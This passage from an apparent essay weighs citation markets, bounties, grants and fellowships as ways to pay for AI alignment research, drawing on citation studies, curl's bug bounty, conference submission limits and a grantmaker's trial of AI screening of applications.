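With a target of ten citations in a year, the average accepted paper would pass even if its authors thought little of it. Even among authors' favourites, the average rejected paper would narrowly miss. Acceptance brings a paper more readers, so the gap between accepted and rejected papers probably exaggerates how well citations detect quality. The gap between papers their authors favoured and those they thought little of is more encouraging, though authors may also promote their favourites more. A few papers collect a large share of all citations, so a typical paper would do worse than these averages suggest.

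*Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) reports that published papers that went through tougher reviews also tend to gain more citations later. The reviewers may have improved these papers, or ambitious papers may have given them more to discuss. Either way, citations evidently contain some information about quality. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) sorted 576 papers by citation count and describes those counts as a "weak proxy" for quality and impact, which seems about right. They may be good enough to screen out the worst entries, but not to decide which of two decent papers should receive $9,000.

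### Busy topics have an advantage

Applied papers and benchmarks typically gain more citations than theoretical papers of similar quality, as *ReviewGuard* (2026) notes. The difference could be very large in alignment, because some topics have so few researchers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted 2,328 safety papers at three leading conferences from 2019 to 2026. Of these, 657 were on interpretability and only 27 on agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason. If one in fifty papers on a topic cited a given earlier paper, that paper would gain about 13 citations in interpretability and at most one in agent foundations.

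A sponsor could compare each paper with others on the same topic from the same year, as *ReviewGuard* does in one of its checks. This would also adjust for the field's growth, which should have made ten citations much easier to reach. The three conferences accepted 26 safety papers in 2020, and the two of them that had announced their 2026 papers accepted 999. In a topic with only a few papers a year, though, one or two citations could move a paper from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

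A citation market also leaves much of the judging to people outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available had a clear link to one of these organisations or their funders. Outsiders may be less biased towards the specialists' favourite ideas, but they may also care less about the sponsor's question. A newcomer who built a database of nearly 4,000 papers for *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* suspected that most weren't substantive, and that academics wrote them largely to gain citations and build reputations. This is one person's impression, but a sponsor who shared it would have little reason to pay by citation count.

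### How long recognition takes

In a VoxEU column, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan describe how they followed more than a million papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Only 11% of papers did this. In the first couple of years, the most novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be in the top 1% for citations, but from the fourth year they were more likely to be. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show a clear advantage.

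Over 14 years, the most novel papers had 40% higher odds of reaching the top 1% of papers by citations. That raises a 1% chance to about 1.4%, so the great majority never become hits, no matter how long a sponsor waits. The delay may also matter less for a target of ten citations, which is far easier to reach. *Is novel research worth doing*, a study of submissions to 49 journals, found that novel papers had slightly more citations after one year.

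Some papers take much longer to be recognized. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) measured late recognition in 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its most-cited year. For each year up to then, they calculated how far the paper's citations fell below the line and divided this by its citations that year (or by 1 if it had none). The sum is the paper's "beauty coefficient".

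For example, a paper that gains no citations for four years and 20 in its fifth has a coefficient of 40. One that gains 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 in successive years has a coefficient of zero. A market that required ten citations within a year would pay for neither, though both reach 20 a year and the second was never really overlooked.

Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between these "sleeping beauties" and ordinary papers. Extreme cases were more common in physics, chemistry and mathematics than in other fields, so citations may also come late for alignment theory. One of the most extreme was a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, which took more than a century to become popular. But most papers peak early, and nearly 90% had already passed their best year and declined sharply. An uncited paper is therefore much more likely to stay obscure than to become widely cited later.

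Highly cited AI papers have been gaining recognition faster. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, examined the most-cited fifth of papers at 13 leading conferences. Their average time to reach 100 citations fell from about 1,100 days to 800 between 2010 and 2019. In computer vision, where researchers can test new methods on standard benchmarks, it fell to 400 days. Li and colleagues suspect that the slower of these highly cited papers are often theoretical.

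Some work related to alignment moves even faster. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that in papers on reward modelling, which trains AI systems on people's preferences, 62% of citations are to work less than two years old. This partly reflects how many papers in the area are new, but it also suggests that a paper has little time to find readers before newer results replace it. A short deadline may therefore be less unfair here than in theoretical research.

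A year can be too short for good alignment work to collect citations. Garrabrant's post on imperfect measures, which won a prize in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, became a paper after about 100 hours of further work. The paper gained seven citations in its first year and about 50 more over the next few years, so it would have failed the ten-citation test after one year and probably passed it during the second. The prize judges had recognised the original post within weeks of their deadline.

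### What the wait costs a beginner

If a project takes three months and the citation deadline is a year after publication, a beginner waits 15 months from the start of their first project to learn how it scored. At the same rate, they would finish four more projects by then without knowing whether the first was any good. They also couldn't tell from a low citation count whether the experiment had a flaw, the question was dull or nobody had noticed the paper. A MATS fellow would have spoken to a mentor at least ten times during the first project.

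A three-year deadline would be fairer to novel work, but the beginner would wait more than three years for a decision. A sponsor could pay part of the reward after a quick check and the rest after three years. If the reward were $9,000, an early payment of $3,000 would cover about two weeks' living costs at the MATS rate. The beginner would still need comments from somebody who had read the paper.

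### Work that the indexes miss

An author can reach a citation target only if the index counts the work. This is a problem in alignment, where much of the research appears in preprints, reports and blog posts. In November 2022, Google Scholar listed only some posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, which hosts some AI safety research. A commenter on *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* found about 48. Two months later, *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* said there was no easy way to cite posts from either site in academic papers. Both problems may have eased since, but a sponsor would need to check before promising to pay by citations.

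Citations to established groups' work can go uncounted too. A former member of one interpretability team said in the comments on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* that some of the team's papers had almost no citations on arXiv, the main site for sharing papers before peer review. The team publishes on its own website, so other researchers presumably cite those versions. Li and colleagues warn that their data source may undercount some highly cited papers because it treats different versions separately. A market's rules would have to name a citation index and explain how to combine the counts for different versions of a paper.

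An outside researcher could turn a forum post into a paper and submit it to arXiv, but its moderators have rejected at least one well-regarded post even after its author reformatted it. Since January 2026, first-time authors have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Before that, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. People without such an address could already need an endorsement, but they now compete for endorsers' attention with first-time authors who have one. If a citation target counted only arXiv papers, a newcomer would in effect need a recommendation, which open competition was supposed to make unnecessary.

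### Does it help to be well known?

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a project that tracks research worldwide, reports that the average AI safety paper had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI papers in general. It used a very broad definition of safety and data up to the end of 2023. Averages at leading universities are much higher. For work published from 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI safety* page gives about 90 citations per paper for Carnegie Mellon, 74 for MIT and 71 for Stanford.

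These figures fit the commenter's objection but don't prove it, because people at these universities may write better papers. A fairer test would compare a paper's citations before and after its author becomes better known. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang did this in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014) for biomedical scientists who received a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Their existing papers gained extra citations after the appointment, but the effect was small and didn't last long. It was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain and when the scientist had relatively low status beforehand.

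The quality of an unknown author's first paper is clearly uncertain, so a newcomer to alignment may lose more than the small average effect suggests, though all the scientists in the study were already successful. Fame doesn't guarantee quick recognition, as the sleeping beauties include a paper on quantum mechanics that Einstein wrote with two colleagues. *Delayed Recognition* lists an author's position in the scientific hierarchy among several possible causes of late recognition, but these are earlier writers' suggestions, not measured effects.

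Contacts may matter more than fame when the target is only ten citations. Suppose a researcher has 20 colleagues who each write three papers a year. The researcher will reach the target if one in six of those papers cites their work, even if nobody else reads it. Those citations could all be honest, since people naturally cite work they have heard about from colleagues. A newcomer with no colleagues has to get all ten from strangers. The commenter therefore seems right, although the evidence that prominence affects citations is weaker than the evidence that it affects reviewers.

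### Buying and manufacturing citations

Chinese universities have paid for publications on a large scale. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, collected 168 reward policies that 100 universities issued between 1999 and 2016. The rewards ranged from $30 to $165,000 per paper, up to 20 times a professor's average annual salary. Most policies set the amount by journal, and 118 paid only the first author.

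One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single journal and received more than half of the university's rewards between 2004 and 2009. The professor's laboratory kept finding new crystal structures and reporting them to the same journal, which was a sensible response to the rewards and needn't have involved fraud. An alignment sponsor that paid for every accepted paper could easily get a similar series, such as the same experiment repeated on one language model after another.

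Some universities switched to paying for citations because they wanted influential papers rather than many papers. Quan and colleagues found 15 such policies. Some paid only above a threshold, much as a citation market would, and some counted citations over three or five years. Quan and colleagues didn't measure how the policies affected research, so it's unclear whether paying for citations worked better than paying for papers.

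Citations can also be bought. Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), posed as a fictional author and bought 50 citations for $300. At that price, ten citations would cost $60, while an author who reached the target in the fixed-price market would make $9,000. Counting only citations from reputable conferences and journals should block most bought citations, though newcomers would also lose some honest ones.

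Language models have made it easier to write papers whose main purpose is to cite somebody. Authors who submit unchecked model output to arXiv now risk a year's suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reports, but the site acts only on "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist. This should deter careless authors, but it won't stop someone from having a model write ten passable papers, correcting the references and adding a citation to a friend's work in each.

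### Other ways to judge work later

LessWrong runs an annual review in which established members vote on the best posts of the previous calendar year. It starts in December, so a post waits one to two years for its review. The author doesn't need credentials, an endorsement or a paper on arXiv, and reviewers often explain what they found useful or wrong. But the vote probably favours clear writing and ideas that many regular readers can use, so a narrow experimental result might do badly even if it was correct.

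Manifold, a play-money prediction market, hosts markets on which posts will finish in the review's top 50. These could give an author an encouraging sign within weeks. But if a sponsor paid according to the forecast, the author's friends would have a reason to push up the price.

Markets can also forecast what an expert panel will decide. In *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, Munafò and colleagues (2015) ran a market on how 33 chemistry departments would do in the UK's 2014 research assessment, which covered six years of work. The traders' forecasts correlated imperfectly with the panel's verdicts. The assessment covers only universities, so outside researchers can't take part. A whole department's reputation is also much easier to judge than one paper by a stranger, so this result is weak evidence of how well a market would do on a single bounty entry.

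Replication is a better test of experimental work. For the question about the agreeable language model, a replication might take a second researcher only a few days. They don't need to know who wrote the paper, so the author's reputation shouldn't matter. Replication favours authors who share their code and work on models small enough for others to run. A successful replication shows that an effect is real, but somebody still has to decide whether it is important.

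A market could reduce the cost of replication. Suppose a sponsor receives 100 papers and each costs $500 to replicate, or $50,000 in total. The sponsor could instead let people bet on whether each paper would replicate, test ten at random for $5,000, and cancel the bets on the rest. Traders wouldn't know which ten the sponsor would test, so they would have a reason to forecast all 100 carefully. The forecasts could then help the sponsor decide which of the other 90 to look at. As with any of these markets, the difficulty would be finding enough traders.

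A sponsor could also ask a panel to read papers two years after publication, when the panel would know which results had held up and how other researchers had used them. The panel would favour people who shared its outlook. Reading every paper would take a lot of time, so the panel could read only those with at least ten citations, a successful replication or a nomination from another researcher. Citations would then be one of several ways to get a paper read, and an author whose work wasn't on arXiv would still have a chance.

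## Who checks the submissions now that AI can write them?

Bounties, prizes and citation markets all need an expert to read at least some of the entries. An open call lets in more people than a fellowship does, but it doesn't give the sponsor more expert time to review their work. The number of good entries is also likely to grow more slowly than the total, because the people best able to answer a question are often the first to hear of it.

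Suppose an expert needs four hours to confirm a good answer. Rejecting a bad one used to take perhaps ten minutes, because confused writing was a fairly reliable warning. If a language model has polished the writing, the expert might need an hour to find the mistake.

| Entries | Good answers | Expert hours per good answer, if a bad entry takes ten minutes | If a bad entry takes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
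| 20 | 4 | 4.7 | 8 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 13 |
| 500 | 15 | 9.4 | 36 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 20.5 | 103 |

A sponsor with 200 expert hours could judge all 100 entries in the second row and find all ten good answers, even if the bad ones were well written. With 2,000 well-written entries, the sponsor could judge only about a tenth in the same time and would find about two good answers. The more open call would produce fewer results despite attracting twice as many good answers. These numbers are invented, but low acceptance rates aren't unusual. Palisade Research received 33 submissions for every award in its misalignment bounty.

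### Rules that make checking cheaper

In its 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the Alignment Research Center left much of the checking to entrants. It gave them a list of situations in which earlier methods had failed, and a proposal had to work in all of them. In one situation, an AI system correctly predicts that somebody will tamper with the cameras, but nothing looks suspicious to a human. Entrants could test their ideas against the list before submitting, and a judge could stop reading after finding one situation in which a proposal failed.

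When several people submitted similar ideas, the center could publish the idea with a new counterexample that later entries also had to overcome. An hour spent finding one flaw could rule out dozens of entries. The center also offered prizes for new counterexamples, so an entrant could earn money by showing that a whole approach was hopeless.

This works for questions where a single failure is enough to reject an answer. Somebody still has to decide whether a proposal handles each situation, and the center did so at its own discretion. A growing list is also hard on people who work slowly. Someone with a full-time job might spend six weekends on a proposal and then find that a new counterexample has ruled it out.

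Hidden tests save more time, because a program does the scoring. But when entries are easy to produce, more of them will pass by luck. If a worthless answer to the question about the agreeable model has a 1% chance of passing, about ten out of 1,000 such answers would pass. The sponsor could test those ten on a second hidden set of conversations, where the chance that any of them would pass again is only about one in ten.

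For a mathematical question, the sponsor can ask for a proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Most entrants could not have written one a few years ago, but AI systems now can, even for very hard mathematics. The sponsor first has to state the claim in the formal language and make sure the statement means what they intended. After that, checking a proof takes almost no expert time, however long it is and whoever wrote it.

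Some alignment theory would suit formal proofs well. Thornley's and Snyder's prizewinning results on agents that humans can shut down are derived from stated assumptions, and a computer could check the derivations. It could also check a guarantee about the error of a method for estimating a network's output. Harms would like more people to try expressing corrigibility in mathematics, but researchers still disagree about what the word means, and a correct proof is of little use if the definition is bad. Judging the definition still takes the same experts. Formal proofs also do little to check experiments on language models, which make up most of the field's work.

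A language model can look for mistakes in ordinary written proofs. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports the results of an AI search for counterexamples to claims in arXiv papers. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, 6% had a major error, meaning a central claim needed reworking. Of 137 papers from August and September, two (1.5%) did. The share of papers with no counterexample rose from 36% to 61%.

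Many of Gehrunger's colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, which probably explains part of the improvement. This may also make the improvement look larger than it is, since they would have removed the mistakes that models are good at finding.

A sponsor could offer entrants AI feedback on their drafts. For the 2026 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, the *Experimental Program* gave interested authors comments from a tool based on Google's Gemini model before the deadline, and did not share those comments with the committee. An outsider with no colleagues to read a draft would probably gain the most from this.

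### What happened to curl's bug bounty

Software projects had to deal with large numbers of AI-written submissions before most research sponsors did. The curl project, which maintains a widely used free program for transferring data, paid people who found security flaws in the program. During 2025 the project received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, tried several ways to stop AI-written reports. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reports that curl received seven submissions within sixteen hours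 in January 2026. The project closed the bounty on 1 February.

Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April worthless reports were no longer a problem, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost everyone was using AI, and about 15% to 16% of the reports identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI. Ending the payments may have driven away people who only wanted money. But people from 27 other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, so better models probably helped too.

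At that rate, curl's security team still has to read six or seven reports for each real vulnerability. But Stenberg later said that more than one report was arriving each day, four or five times as many as in 2024, and that handling them took almost all of Stenberg's working time. The reports run to hundreds of lines, but they often include code that demonstrates the flaw, which makes checking easier. Writing that code used to be a difficult part of the reporter's job.

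Good submissions can overwhelm a sponsor's experts just as bad ones can. The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund jointly, had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the fund stopped taking new submissions because AI was helping people find flaws faster than projects could fix them. Node.js, a volunteer project that relied on the fund, then stopped paying for reports because it had no budget of its own.

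Some bounty programs still get many bad reports. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source software bounty on 1 October 2026. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, the "vast majority" of them invalid. It had still been offering money, which may partly explain why its experience differed from curl's.

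### Twice as many papers at STOC

STOC received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. Its committee worried that people could now use AI to make progress on important problems without understanding them, and would then be unable to answer questions at the conference. For 2027 it limited each author to five papers and made every submission public with its authors' names. It also required a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

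The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers, slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought likely. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, the average load would rise from 24 papers to about 50, though outside reviewers will take some of the work. The limit may have kept the number of papers down, but it can't prevent growth from new authors who submit one paper each.

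### How Harms screened 100 applications

A grant application is easier to fake than a finished result, because it contains no result to test. In August 2026, Harms read over 100 applications to the Corrigibility Research Fund. On first reading, about 75% seemed unpromising, 15% promising and 10% very promising. Harms then had Claude assess 93 of them separately, using a draft of Harms's guidelines and background research on each applicant.

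Claude's verdict matched Harms's for 73% of the applications and differed only in degree for another 6%. For the remaining fifth, one verdict was favourable and the other wasn't.

| How Harms settled the disagreement | Harms favourable, Claude unfavourable | Claude favourable, Harms unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Harms adopted Claude's verdict | 9% | 4% |
| Claude's verdict changed after Harms added to the guidelines | 1% | 3% |
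| Harms overrode Claude | 1% | 2% |

Harms gave way in about 12 of these disagreements, roughly two-thirds. The applicant lost a favourable verdict in about eight of those cases and gained one in about four.

The high level of agreement isn't good evidence that Claude judges applications well. As Harms pointed out, labeling every application "Not Promising" would have produced more agreement, since 75% of them were unpromising. Some of the later agreement came from Harms adding guidelines about things Claude had missed, and Claude could also see some of Harms's email replies to applicants. The exercise did give Harms a reason to look again at a few borderline applications. It took about 13 hours, or eight minutes per application, and Harms did other work during much of that time.

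Claude also often gave applicants too much credit when their technical claims matched code it could run, such as the number of tests a program passed. Harms was more worried about people who only pretended to understand corrigibility, perhaps citing Harms's work because an AI agent had told them to. Claude rated two such applicants as promising, and Harms overrode it. Both were established academics, so the problem isn't limited to outsiders.

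Harms counted AI-sounding prose against an application. Some applicants have good reasons to write with AI, such as poor English or being too busy with research to write by hand. But Harms thought it could also mean that they weren't very motivated, couldn't tell how bad the writing was, or had told an agent to find money. Harms admitted that this rule makes it harder to fund brilliant outsiders who don't know how to write a persuasive application, and saw no way to avoid this. By Claude's estimate, about a third of the applicants were from Asia, Africa or the Middle East, and some of them presumably used a model because English wasn't their first language.

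A sponsor who pays for finished work can sometimes avoid this rule, because the judge of a program or a formal proof can ignore how its description sounds. But the judge of an essay or an informal theory has little to assess except the prose, and would face the same dilemma as Harms.

### What filters cost newcomers

AI screening could save the most time. Suppose a model screens the 2,000 well-written entries in the earlier example and passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The expert would then spend 270 hours reading 216 entries, instead of 2,060 hours reading them all. Each good answer found would take 15 hours of the expert's time instead of 103.

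But the model would also reject two good answers, and the sponsor would struggle to find out. An expert who spent about 100 hours checking 100 randomly chosen rejects would have only a one-in-nine chance of finding either of them. It would be cheaper to mix in a few answers that experts already know are good, rewritten as a beginner might write them, and count how many the model rejects.

Kane doubted that models could do a full review, but suggested using them to check for typos, style, earlier work and whether a paper answers the question. Checking for earlier work and relevance seems fair. Penalising typos and clumsy style would mostly hurt people who are new to academic writing or to English. If the sponsor let entrants run these checks before submitting, beginners would get quick feedback, but people with worthless entries could keep rewriting them until they passed.

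Research conferences differ on how much reviewers may rely on AI. STOC lets reviewers use it to check correctness and earlier work, as long as they make the final judgement themselves. AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics, forbids reviewers from using a model to write their reviews.

An entry deposit would discourage people from submitting work that is unlikely to win. Suppose an expert who costs $100 an hour takes two hours to judge each entry, and entrants who don't win lose a $200 deposit, which covers that cost. For a $20,000 bounty, entering would pay on average only for people with at least a 1% chance of winning. For a $500 bounty, they would need a 29% chance, which would put off most honest entrants as well.

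Deposits therefore suit large bounties better, but $200 is still a lot of money to someone with no income. The sponsor could return the deposit to anyone who made an honest attempt, since the judge could usually tell from the entry. Newcomers would still face some risk, because they can't be sure what a judge will consider honest. Deposits also bring in money to pay judges, but that helps only if qualified people have time to judge.

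A limit on entries per person barely affects most newcomers if it applies equally to everyone. ICLR, a machine learning conference, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before, by STOC's count. ICLR now allows 20 papers per author, a number that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded in 2026.

ICLR's stricter limit applies only to newcomers. Someone who has never published at a major conference in the field may submit only one paper without a co-author who qualifies as a reviewer. In 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author who qualified. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by its own reviewers, so it needed about twice as many full reviews for each paper it accepted from this group. It still found many of the group's papers excellent.

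The rule won't hurt an outside researcher who has only one paper, but someone with three has to choose among them or find an established co-author. ICLR concedes that some reviewers may offer to put their names on work they didn't do. STOC's rules create a similar hidden obstacle, because authors must post their papers on arXiv, where a first-time author needs an endorsement. Authors can ask the committee chair for an exception.

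Limiting each person to one entry per question seems reasonable for a bounty. The sponsor would have to stop people from entering under several names, as curl's experience with bans shows, but asking everyone for identity documents might put off people who prefer to compete under a pseudonym.

Interviews are better for finding out whether entrants understand their own work. Half an hour with each of 20 finalists takes ten hours, much less time than reading hundreds of papers. Harms held video calls with a handful of finalists who were hard to judge. A newcomer who writes badly may explain an experiment well in conversation, though others will be nervous or struggle with spoken English. A recorded video like STOC's gives people time to prepare, but they can read out a script that a model wrote. Both methods reveal who the entrant is, so the judge should score the written work first. Interviews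 also come too late for anyone an earlier screen rejected for AI-sounding prose.

Relying on reputation takes the least expert time but most undermines the purpose of an open call. Saunders (2026) argues in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?* that people go back to trusting names and track records when checking the work is impractical. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bug bounty into public and private schemes in response to AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

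Harms was also tempted to judge applicants by their history, which was often more informative than the application. But Harms saw that this steers money towards people who are already known, and was most interested in relative outsiders who had cared about corrigibility before the fund existed.

A sponsor can let people build a reputation within the bounty programme. Anyone could submit one answer, and those whose answers were sound could then submit more or attempt larger bounties. Prime Intellect does something close to this. The limits still slow newcomers down, but they can overcome them by doing good work, without needing to know anybody.

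For most alignment questions, the fairest approach is probably to run any automatic tests first, allow one entry per person, and interview only the people who are about to be paid. Requiring a deposit, or letting an AI reject entries that no human has read, would be harder to justify unless there were too many entries to manage any other way.

### What does winning say about the winner?

Kane hoped that a good answer to a bounty question would be strong evidence of ability. *Writing a paper is no longer a signal* (Lemire, 2026) casts doubt on this. Lemire, a journal editor, notes that a scientific paper used to take enormous effort to write, and a very productive professor might manage five solid ones a year. A finished paper is no longer evidence of that effort. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that work done almost entirely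 by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major theory conferences.

Suppose one in ten people who attempt a bounty would make a good researcher, and the sponsor pays everyone who gets the right answer. If half of the good researchers and 2% of the others succeed without AI, about 74% of winners are good researchers. If AI raises those success rates to 80% and 30%, the share falls to about 23%, so an employer who hired winners without further checks would usually hire someone who isn't a good researcher.

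An interview could restore most of the lost information. If 90% of the good researchers and 10% of the other winners could answer an expert's questions about their work, about 73% of those who passed would be good researchers. The employer would interview only the winners, which would take far less time than interviewing every applicant for a job.

Asking people how they used AI may help too. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) proposes that journals and conferences require detailed statements, and it includes its own list of the tasks, such as checking facts, for which Kretschmer used a model. But curl's form shows how quickly people stop answering honestly when honesty puts them at a disadvantage. After an AI detector flagged 273 of the 969 papers in one of its 2026 tracks, NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, required authors whose papers showed heavy AI use to provide an audit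 trail of how they had produced them. An outsider could easily keep such a record if the sponsor asked for it at the start, but might not be able to reconstruct one afterwards.

A sponsor who only wants the answer may not care who or what found it, but could also give the question to a model directly. Questions with precise terms and automatic checks suit bounties best, and they are also the easiest to hand over to AI. After Wentworth and Lorell closed their $500 bounty on natural latents, Lorell eventually published the proof, with help from language models. Outside researchers will earn money from such questions only if they can get better results from the models than the sponsor can, or get the same results more cheaply.

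People may still be better than AI at choosing what to study. ICLR's organisers think current AI systems have poor taste in research questions, even when their results are correct. A bounty doesn't test that skill, because the sponsor has already chosen the question. A contest that lets entrants choose their own questions would reveal more about their judgement, but the entries would be harder to check.

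An employer could instead offer a bounty winner a short paid trial on a related problem. Two weeks at the MATS rate would cost about $3,000. The trial should allow AI, since the winner would use it in the job. The employer could then see whether the winner notices when the model is wrong.

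## Would the same money and expert time do more through grants or fellowships?

Paying for results still takes up experts' time, which they could spend on other work. Neel Nanda, who mentors MATS fellows, told Kane that an hour of mentoring would probably produce more research than an hour spent setting and judging bounties. Good bounty questions are hard to write because they must be both important and precise, and checking the answers would take so long that bounties would hardly relieve the shortage of mentors.

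The best argument for Nanda's view is that mentors can catch mistakes earlier than judges can. A mentor who spots a dead end in the second week saves a fellow the next ten weeks of work, but a judge sees the same flaw only once the paper is finished, when rejecting it saves only the sponsor's money. Judges also spend much of their time on entries that were never going to win. Kane accepted part of this argument: bounties would spare programme staff from arranging visas, housing and stipends, but would give researchers more papers to review.

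### Mentoring hours per paper

According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers over four years, or about one paper for every three fellows. If a mentor meets each fellow for an hour a week over ten to twelve weeks, that is 10 to 12 hours of mentor time per fellow, or about 30 to 36 hours per paper. At two or three hours a week, it is about 60 to 107 hours per paper.

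In the invented example of a bounty with polished but wrong entries, each good answer took 13 hours of expert time with 100 entries, 36 with 500 and 103 with 2,000. On these figures, mentoring uses expert time better only when a bounty attracts many entries. But the bounty figures leave out the time needed to write the question, and an answer may be worth less than a paper. The MATS figures leave out the time mentors spend choosing fellows and the papers recent fellows have yet to publish. Nanda is probably right about most open-ended questions, but not about questions that a program can score.

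Mentors may also be able to take more fellows. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 20 mentors had 63 fellows, or about three each. By summer 2026, 100 mentors had 120 fellows. At the earlier ratio they would have had room for over 300, though some may share fellows or refuse to take more than one. MATS found that mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even though the later cohorts were somewhat larger, so there is no sign yet that expansion has lowered quality.

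### What a fellowship buys

Each summer 2026 fellow received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals, travel and help from a research manager. The stipend and computing alone come to $27,000 per fellow. At one paper for every three fellows, that is about $80,000 per paper, nearly the same as the £60,000 bounty for nine months' work. The full cost of the fellowship is higher, but the program also pays people whose projects fail and trains them for their next project.

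Most fellows eventually publish something. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* covers 199 people from the three cohorts from winter 2023–24 to winter 2024–25, and 146 of them (73%) had at least one publication. There can still be only one paper for every three fellows, because several fellows can share a paper. In the summer 2024 cohort, 94% of those who appear to have stayed on for an extension had published, compared with 62% of the rest. The extra months may have helped, but stronger fellows were probably also more likely to stay.

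About 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded organisations, according to *Applying to MATS*. In an earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first interview. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer.

MATS also asked alumni in 2025 how the fellowship had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 people), but 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The people who answered were probably the more successful alumni. A résumé or a reference can also help one applicant get a job ahead of another without increasing the amount of research done.

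### How much is selection?

MATS fellows were unusually promising before they arrived, and some would have published without the program. Given a pair of fellows, only one of whom later published, a statistical model using only their application data could pick the right one about three-quarters of the time. MATS tested the model on the same small cohorts it had used to build it, so the model would probably do worse on new applicants. In the two most recent of these cohorts, the best single predictor was the score reviewers gave to an applicant's existing publications.

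If half of the papers would have appeared anyway, each additional paper cost at least $160,000 and took 60 to 72 hours of mentoring. The same correction applies to bounties, since some winners would have done the work without payment. MATS could learn more about its own effect by following the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list, whom mentors had also ranked, and comparing them with those who received offers.

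Selectors also make mistakes. For three cohorts, scores on a timed coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped more than any other kind of reference, which put applicants who knew nobody in the field at a disadvantage.

It's hard to tell how many fellows arrived without credentials. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that 2% of applicants in each of the four cohorts before summer 2026 hadn't been to college. Of the winter 2023–24 fellows, 48% were still studying for a degree and 17% had a master's as their highest degree, but a student can already have several papers. The *Roadmap*'s guess that the median fellow has a first-author paper suggests that few arrive with no record.

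One commenter on Kane's post had seen people with several AI safety publications win places on SPAR, the part-time programme, and suggested separate fellowships for beginners and experienced researchers so that mentors' time would go to those who needed it. This would help outside researchers without a new payment system. The student who ran experiments at home reported that AI systems already did part of a mentor's job by giving quick feedback and summarising earlier work. Beginners with this help may need less of a mentor's time, whether they join a fellowship or try for a bounty.

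### Eight grants from 100 applications

A grant can support a newcomer without a weekly mentor. Applicants to the Corrigibility Research Fund's first round asked for about $2.5 million. Harms's eight grants totaled $132,000, roughly 5% of that.

| Recipient | Background | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Kahn | Graduate student, new to the field | $35,000 |
| Jared Glover | Robotics founder with a doctorate, changing career | $20,000 |
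| Florian Dietz | Independent alignment researcher | $20,000 |
| Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu | Philosophy graduate and Princeton economist | $20,000 |
| Rubi Hudson | Established author on corrigibility | $20,000 |
| Alfaxad Eyembe | AI engineer in Tokyo | $12,500 |
| Ben Saudek | Undergraduate | $3,000 |
| Nick R. | Physician with experience of palliative care | $1,500 |

Six of the eight grants, worth $92,000, went to people new to alignment. Kahn, Eyembe, Saudek and Nick R., the clearest cases of outside researchers, received $52,000 in total. Harms thinks many of the grantees may not deliver much, but sees this as a sign that the fund is taking the right risks. Harms also thinks that paying $25,000 to draw someone into alignment can matter much more than the project it funds.

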